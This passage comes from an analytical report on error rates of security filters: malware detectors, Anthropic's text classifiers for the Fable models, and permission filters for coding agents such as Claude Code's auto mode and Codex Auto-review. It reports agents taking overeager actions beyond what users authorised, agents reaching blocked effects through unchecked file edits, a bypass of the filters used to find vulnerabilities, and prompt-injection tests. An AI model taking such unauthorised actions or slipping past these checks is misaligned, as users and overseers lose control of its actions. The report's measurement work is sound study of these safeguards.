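| Neural network, new method | 58.4% | 58.6% | 4.3% |
| Neural network, gradient training | 66.2% | 37.9% | 26.5% |

With the new method, the detector averaged about 2.5 errors on the 58 documents and never made more than five. Raff and colleagues describe this as a 23-fold reduction in false alarms. That figure is relative to the original detector's 58 errors, so a customer wouldn't necessarily see 23 times fewer false alarms in total.

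The corrections also made the detector less likely to flag other documents. Its false-positive rate on the large test set fell from 0.1% to about 0.0014%, but its detection rate fell from 58% to 28%. If the customer sent the altered weights back, the vendor could reset the threshold to allow 0.1% false positives again. Resetting it restored the detection rate to 58% without bringing back any of the 58 false alarms, and the customer did not have to send any documents.

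The main drawback is that customers give up a much better detector. Out of 1,000 malicious documents, the decision trees would miss about 4 and the neural network more than 400. Raff and colleagues argue that the neural network is still better than no detector, which is what customers are left with if they get frustrated and switch theirs off. They would keep the decision trees for everyone else, and return a customer to them once a new version handled that customer's documents correctly. They also suggest running both and treating disagreements as low-priority alerts.

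The test may also overstate how well the method works. Most of the 58 documents came from two tools, so learning from one document probably helped a great deal with the next. False alarms on unrelated programs might each need their own correction. The safety check estimates damage to the detector as a whole and does not check that the document is harmless. If an attacker persuaded an employee to approve one malicious document, the estimated damage could be small enough for the software to accept. The researchers excluded deliberate attacks on the model from the study.

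### False alarms that nobody reports

Incident reports mostly describe failures that disrupted many people at once, so they are a poor guide to how often learned models go wrong. Errors spread over thousands of obscure programs don't make the news. Signatures or rules caused the three mass failures with a known cause, but the record of learned models in AI ATAC is a reason not to infer that they are safer.

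Many people also never learn that an alarm was false. The administrators who rebuilt their systems in May 2026 found out because others had received the same alarm and somebody checked the certificates. If Defender had flagged a program that only they used, they would probably still believe they had removed a trojan. Other people suspect a mistake but switch to a different program instead of appealing, and the developer loses a customer. Companies with confidential documents may decide not to appeal because doing so could expose them.

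A vendor could get a better estimate by having analysts examine a random sample of blocked files, including those nobody had complained about. The analysts would still be unsure about some files, as with the unclassifiable downloads that Trend Micro studied.

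## Filters that block AI text: production figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more about the block rates of its text filters than Microsoft has about those of block at first sight. Most of Anthropic's figures are shares of traffic, and only a few are informative about errors. The earliest figures are for Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

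### Training a filter from written rules

A malware filter learns from files that people have collected and labelled. Real conversations in which people ask an AI model how to make nerve agents are presumably scarce, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write the examples. The researchers began with a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules for what the filter should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons list acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, and high-school chemistry and common medications as harmless.

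A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known attacks, and added ordinary harmless text from contractors. To change what the filter blocks, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

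The 2025 system had one filter for the user's prompt and another for the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer filter scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. A single score above the threshold stopped the answer permanently, so the filter had many chances to stop a long harmless answer by mistake.

An early prototype was very hard to get past. Participants in a bug-bounty programme attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples. Using the same rules as the prototype, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

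### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 2026 system, whose first stage is a linear probe. The probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and sums the results to get the log-odds that an exchange is harmful. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The researchers took two steps to stop a single odd word from cutting off a harmless answer. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and they gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. This weighting heavily penalises high scores in a harmless answer, and it also lets the probe give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

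If the probe's score is high enough, a second filter, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe log-odds + 0.45 × second filter's log-odds

If the probe gives an 88% probability of harm (log-odds of 2) and the second filter gives 5% (log-odds of −3), the combined log-odds are −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. An exchange that scores high on the probe alone can therefore get through.

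In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared nearly all of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked that traffic itself, the flag rate would have been about 110 times as high. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for subjects such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get past the safeguards.

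The 2026 system adds 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's version of the older design. An intermediate version, which used a small separate classifier in place of the probe, refused slightly less traffic (0.036%) but needed about eight times as much computation.

It is less certain that the new system misses fewer attacks. Paid testers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The figures are also not false-negative rates, because they count successful methods of attack.

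### How Anthropic measured 0.38% and 0.05%

Anthropic's headline figure for the 2025 system is a 0.38% refusal rate, and Anthropic describes the change to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the two figures measure rather different things:

| System | What its rules covered | Result | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without the filters | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
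| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | All four kinds of weapon | 0.073% refused | The first week on live traffic |
| 2026 system | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% flagged | A month of live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The fairest comparison is probably between 0.073% and 0.05%, a drop of about a third. It is still rough, because the traffic came from different periods and the thresholds may not have been equally strict.

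The 0.38% figure also rests on only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. It is a share of conversations, whereas 0.05% is a share of queries. If each conversation contained eight queries and flags fell at random, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect 0.4% of conversations, about the same as in 2025. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that share lower.

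The 0.05% comes from what Anthropic calls a shadow deployment, a trial in which a filter scores real traffic, normally without its verdicts affecting users. This shows how much the filter would block under ordinary conditions, which a set of test questions can't do. But when no one is blocked, users have nothing to appeal, so the trial lacks even the incomplete evidence of mistakes that appeals provide.

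### What a flag rate leaves out

Anthropic's summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries". *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries, which includes any harmful ones. If b is the base rate, d the share of harmful queries that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, then:

flag rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

The trial measured only the left-hand side, the flag rate. If 10 of the 500 queries flagged per million were harmful, the precision would be 2% and the false-positive rate about 0.049%. If 400 were harmful, the precision would be 80% and the false-positive rate 0.01%. Reviewers could find out which is closer by reading a random sample, as with blocked files, and 500 per million is few enough to make that practical.

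The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. When harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is low. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful queries the filter misses, because a filter that never flagged anything would miss all of them and have a flag rate of zero. Reading a random sample of unflagged queries wouldn't help much, since nearly all of the sample would be harmless.

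The average also doesn't show whose queries get blocked. If 1% of queries were about chemistry and biology, and all the flagged queries came from that group, 5% of the group would be blocked. Some evidence fits this kind of pattern. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

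### June 2026: Fable 5 and its safety margin

These issues became much more visible on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use at the time. According to Anthropic, the model could do serious damage if misused, especially through cyberattacks and biological research. Its filters therefore covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers).

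Anthropic sends most flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, and tells the user about the switch. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with some of the filters removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

The filters also had a wide safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Because of the margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filter is likely to reach only the harmless material just inside the boundary. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject.

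At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session with at least one fallback, whether or not the fallback was justified. A session can contain dozens of requests, so the share of harmless requests blocked was probably well below 5% for most people, though it could be far higher for those who work in security or biology all day. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief misread the figure as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that his team's legitimate prompts had triggered the filters much more often. His experience is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which is an average.

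Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had a similar complaint. He told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, threat detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. If that was typical, the filter was detecting the subject of cybersecurity and hardly distinguishing attack from defence. Lee was describing his first tests and did not say how often this happened, but Anthropic later said it did not intend to block activities such as incident response.

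Another safeguard, which restricted help with developing advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. After a backlash that included AI safety experts, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the filters. Hiding a block is a particularly bad way to handle errors, because users who don't know a filter has interfered can't report it and will probably conclude that the model is worse than it is.

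### What outside testers measured

Benchmark questions offer something close to a labelled test of over-blocking. People write them to measure what a model knows or can do, and almost all of them are presumably harmless, so a block on one is nearly always a false positive. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects what several testing organisations found in June:

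| Tester or test | What it covers | Blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of useful work and knowledge | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The Vals AI result independently confirms that the filters blocked almost everything in these two fields. The other rates depend largely on how much science each test contains, so none estimates the rate for ordinary users, who ask far fewer graduate-level science questions. But they show that the figure of 5% of sessions was compatible with very heavy blocking in particular fields.

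Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked, and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. The difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. On the broader Vals Index, counting blocks as failures reduced the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

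Fallback reduced performance more on Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters brought in Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may exist because the blocked tasks were harder. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the overall pass rate should have been about 21%, but the evaluators reported 22%.

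### July: a bypass closed and more coding blocked

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government applied export controls to it on 12 June. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's filters and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity filter.

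Anthropic says that the new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well the filter would block others. Anthropic also acknowledges that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often.

The direct gain in safety may have been small. By Anthropic's account, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If that account is right, each miss did little harm, and the threshold formula gives little reason to block more harmless coding. But the bypass had just taken Anthropic's best model off the market for over two weeks. The formula counts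 only harm from misuse, so it leaves out this loss, which must have mattered a great deal to the company.

Later in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filters were supposed to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
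| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, incident response | Allow, although some will fall inside the safety margin |

This list makes complaints easier to judge, but it also shows that people can count false positives differently. Suppose a bank hires someone to test its defences, and Fable 5 refuses to help. The request is harmless, so the block is a false positive in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic intended to block it, because the same request from a criminal would look identical. A count of unintended blocks would exclude cases like this, so it would probably be much lower than the number of harmless requests blocked.

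### August to November: narrower filters

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A question about such a toxin alone gives a filter little evidence of whether the person wants a medicine or a poison.

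Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology filter's constitution, with expert advice, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then generated new training examples and retrained the filter to let through questions about symptoms, laboratory results, school biology and clinical work. In the company's tests, the early August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

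The 85% figure is the drop in the number of fallbacks, so it doesn't give the old or new false-positive rate. Still, most of the fallbacks that disappeared must have been false positives, unless the new filter misses far more harmful requests than the old one did. Anthropic checked that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no false-negative rate from before or after the change. A higher threshold for blocking could explain part of the drop. The rewritten rules suggest that the filter itself also improved, but only comparing how many harmful requests each version missed could confirm it.

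On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, because a second 85% cut would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

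Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It is still the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology filters added, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The filters remain broad in places. Anthropic's help page for all three Fable versions, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It also says that a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including drug design, still go to another model, and it doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

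### What a fallback costs the user

A fallback usually does less harm than a refusal, as the GPQA scores show, and this lowers F, the loss from a wrong block, in the threshold formula. If a miss is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the threshold is 1%. If answering with the weaker model does only a tenth as much harm as refusing, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A company that adopts fallback therefore has a reason to accept more wrong blocks.

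That calculation assumes that the weaker model gives no help with a harmful request. Opus models have their own filters, but if Opus 4.8 could supply part of what an attacker wanted, sending the request there would prevent only part of the harm. Fallback works best when the weaker model can do nearly all the harmless work and little of the dangerous work. Whether it can depends on the subject.

A fallback can also affect later answers, because in Claude's apps the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. Changing it back may trigger the filter again, since the original request is still part of the conversation. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a person can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses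 the conversation. Developers who use Claude in their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, are refused outright.

Anthropic's billing rules offer a clue to how false-positive rates compare across its filter categories. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if the reason was biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It says these categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, and that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. Early blocks in other categories, mainly cybersecurity, are free, so cybersecurity presumably had a higher false-positive rate. A biologist whose harmless request is blocked early now pays for that request as well as for the Opus answer.

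### Was the broad blocking worth it?

Anthropic argues that broad filters let most people use Fable 5 sooner, because it would otherwise have held the model back for "weeks or months" while it improved the filters. The dates partly support this. The better biology filter arrived about two months after launch, and Fable 5 was available for roughly six weeks of that time. If Anthropic had waited for that filter, programmers and office workers would have lost those six weeks of use. Biologists would have lost little, since the model sent almost all their questions to Opus anyway. Anthropic also argues that a single missed request in biology could cause catastrophic harm, which would be hard to undo by tightening the filter afterwards.

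I̶t is harder to apply this argument to cybersecurity.

The filters obstruct defenders who could use the model to find and repair vulnerabilities before criminals exploit them. A wrong block can therefore reduce safety as well as convenience by leaving software open to attack. Criminals can also turn to other models for the simpler tasks, as Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon technique showed. The critics' case is strongest for routine work such as Lee's, where blocking Fable 5 withholds little from an attacker, and weaker for finding vulnerabilities that no other available model can find.

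*Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that customers can't easily tell what they are buying. Testing without the filters measures a model that the public can't use, and scores from tests that include them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. A business that tested Fable 5 in June would have found it much worse for clinical questions than one that tested it in late August.

Neither side has the figures to settle the matter. Anthropic would need to show how many harmful requests the wide margin stopped that a narrower one would have let through. Critics would need the number of harmless requests blocked and some estimate of what people lost by getting an answer from Opus instead.

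### Verified access

A filter often can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm by the request alone, but information about the person can help. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security work. Since November, organisations have been able to apply for access to Mythos through both programmes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also relaxes restrictions on security work for users who verify their identity.

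Verification works by changing the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose 1 in 100 requests of a certain kind is harmful when it comes from the general public, but only 1 in 10,000 when it comes from a verified researcher. A filter that blocks anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful should block such a request from an unknown user and allow it from a verified one. Like code signing, verification fails if criminals obtain somebody else's credentials. An approved employee can also misuse the access, and may do more damage than an outsider because the filters are weaker.

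Verification can also hurt harmless users who aren't verified. Suppose one of 1,000 requests for help with penetration testing is harmful. If the professionals who made 600 of the harmless requests move to a verified programme, the harmful share of the rest rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. Under the formula, the company then has more reason to block everyone who remains, including students and independent researchers who may have no employer to vouch for them.

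## Filters that block AI agents' actions: experiments and production data

An AI agent can run hundreds of commands in one session, so a filter on its actions has many more chances to make a mistake than a filter on a single answer. Under the older arrangement, the agent stopped before each risky command and asked the user. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, an alternative for its programming agent Claude Code in which a filter decides instead. One reason was approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one command after another stop paying attention to them.

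### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so someone who read every prompt closely would also accept nearly all of them, and the high rates don't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But many have also arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, almost half of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed nearly anything, such as a rule that permits any command that starts Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

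*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully.

Reading the prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

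*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% early on to 36.8% later, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. The agents may have improved over the study's seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

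### How auto mode decides

File reads, project edits and commands that match a narrow rule skip the filter. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends users' broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip it too.

Everything else goes to a language model, which judges it in up to two stages. In the fast stage, the model is told to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to allow the command, it runs. If the verdict is to block it, the model reviews the same material again in a second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides. This is a cascade, like Anthropic's text filters.

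The model follows written rules, which by default block actions such as deploying software to customers, mass deletions in cloud storage and force pushes (overwriting a project's shared history). Users can override many of these rules, but only by naming the action. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands from the filter's input. Those results can include web pages or files in which an attacker has planted instructions, and removing them keeps the instructions from reaching the filter. But the filter may then lack evidence it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job identified only by a number, the filter can't check whose job it is when the owner was named only in an earlier command's output.

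When the filter blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. Trying another route suits a user who objects to the method, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that it can feel like overreach to a user who objects to the aim. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there was nobody to ask, it originally ended the run, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* now says that Claude keeps working without running the blocked action.

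Claude Code also denies an action if the filter returns no verdict, whereas Defender lets a file run without one. Denying the action makes sense for an agent because it can often do the job another way, while a person locked out of a program usually can't.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary calls (requests by the agent to run a command or use a tool) from Anthropic employees' sessions. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

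| | False positives on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can clear a call that the fast stage flagged, but it never examines a call that the fast stage allowed, so adding it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million calls, the reasoning stage prevents about 81,000 wrong blocks but lets through about 104 dangerous calls that the fast stage would have blocked. It is therefore worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. A wrong block often means just one retry for the agent, and losing a production database is far more than 780 times as bad as that, though most overeager actions do much less damage.

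At the same base rate, about 17% of the actions that auto mode blocks would be dangerous. *StepShield* (2026) reports that agents had gone rogue in 8.1% of its test cases and that about 60% of its best monitor's alerts were correct. If 1 case in 1,000 were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the filter missed 9, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample includes only actions that an employee denied or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The filter could be better or worse at catching those.

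Sampling error matters much less for the false-positive rate, which corresponds to about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the calls were harmless, and its employees' work may differ from its customers'.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), as permission for a force push the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the filter's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects.

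### Errors over a long session

A small error rate per call can affect most long sessions. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and a session sends it 200 of them, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. The fast stage alone would wrongly block an average of 17 of those calls, and many sessions would reach the limit of 20.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If the filter's configuration doesn't identify a storage server as the user's company's, the filter may block every upload there. Anthropic says in its configuration guide that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the filter lacks such information, which an administrator can supply by listing the company's servers and code repositories. At an error rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 calls has 0.8 wrong blocks on average. If wrong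 blocks always came in groups of four, only a fifth of such sessions would have any, but those sessions would be much more annoying. If errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would occur in only about one session in 80,000. A user who reaches the limit of three in a row can therefore be fairly sure that either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the filter keeps making the same mistake.

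*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Gusto, a technology company, found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. With independent errors at 0.4% per call, wrong blocks alone would produce that figure if each session sent about 26 harmless calls to the filter. A filter that made no mistakes would also produce it if the agent attempted something dangerous in one session in ten. Gusto would have to sort the denials into right and wrong ones to know whether the filter does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, which Vorwerck takes the 10% as evidence of.

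The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts, because an agent usually tries something else after a block. If it pursued the same harmful aim by three different routes, and the filter had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a filter that blocks one route is likely to block similar ones. Falling back to the user after three consecutive blocks prevents a long series of further attempts.

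### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between its filter and people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when a tester approved the prompt.

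The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the filter rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so reviewers who catch this few of the missed commands add almost nothing to the filter.

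Testers also became less vigilant as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed the same. This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% acceptance rate, because all of these commands should have been rejected.

With so many testers, chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. How far the result applies to ordinary work is less clear. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects weren't at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the prompts mattered. A developer whose agent can reach an employer's customer database has a stronger reason to read the prompts.

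The experiment also didn't measure false positives, so a filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March is partial evidence, but Anthropic measured it on different commands with an earlier model and has since changed the filter. Running the August version on the harmless commands from the same sessions would have given both error rates under the same conditions.

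The comparison is also with typical reviewers. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic's Cat Wu told the developer Simon Willison that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with "the average human reviewer". But in March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

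### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

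Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 6.3% of those contained serious harm, there would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions and 2.4% of those contained serious harm, there would be 72. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total number of sessions for each mode, so the figures don't rule this out.

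Users also chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval when more is at stake. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode to check each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more opportunities to damage a production database, however well users review the commands. Assigning the mode at random and counting harm in all sessions would avoid both problems.

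### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex, its programming agent. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and, by default, no network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review denied 7 of them, and Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

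Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If all of those requests were harmless, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. The true rate is lower if users approved some requests they shouldn't have.

Auto-review's rate of wrong denials, 0.9%, is about twice auto mode's 0.4%, but it applies only to the roughly 7% of Codex's actions that Auto-review judges. In a session with 200 actions, about 14 would go to review, and the chance of at least one wrong denial would be about 12% if errors were independent. Anthropic's March figures don't include the share of Claude Code's actions that reach the filter, so the same calculation isn't possible for auto mode.

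The miss rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of real ones. Anthropic's filter also missed a smaller share of synthetic cases, but those were data leaks, not overeager actions.

The two products also set different limits on denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex interrupts its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. This suits long runs better than Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks per session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a run that sent 5,000 harmless calls to the filter would accumulate 20 wrong blocks on average, enough to reach Claude Code's limit. Codex's ten-denial limit is reached only if the filter rejects a fifth of what it has recently reviewed.

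Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The filter probably contributed little to Anthropic's result, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with Claude Code's permission checks off. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol let 19.03% of attacks succeed, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which may perform differently.

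### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), found far higher error rates on ambiguous requests. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up files, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Of the actions that went too far, 81% got through. One reason was that the filter doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, for instance, the agent could get the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions it did check, the filter still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of the rest.

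In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a similar Chinese product. They recorded what the agents tried to do, then submitted the same actions to the filters again with a sentence added to each request that stated what the agent was allowed to change:

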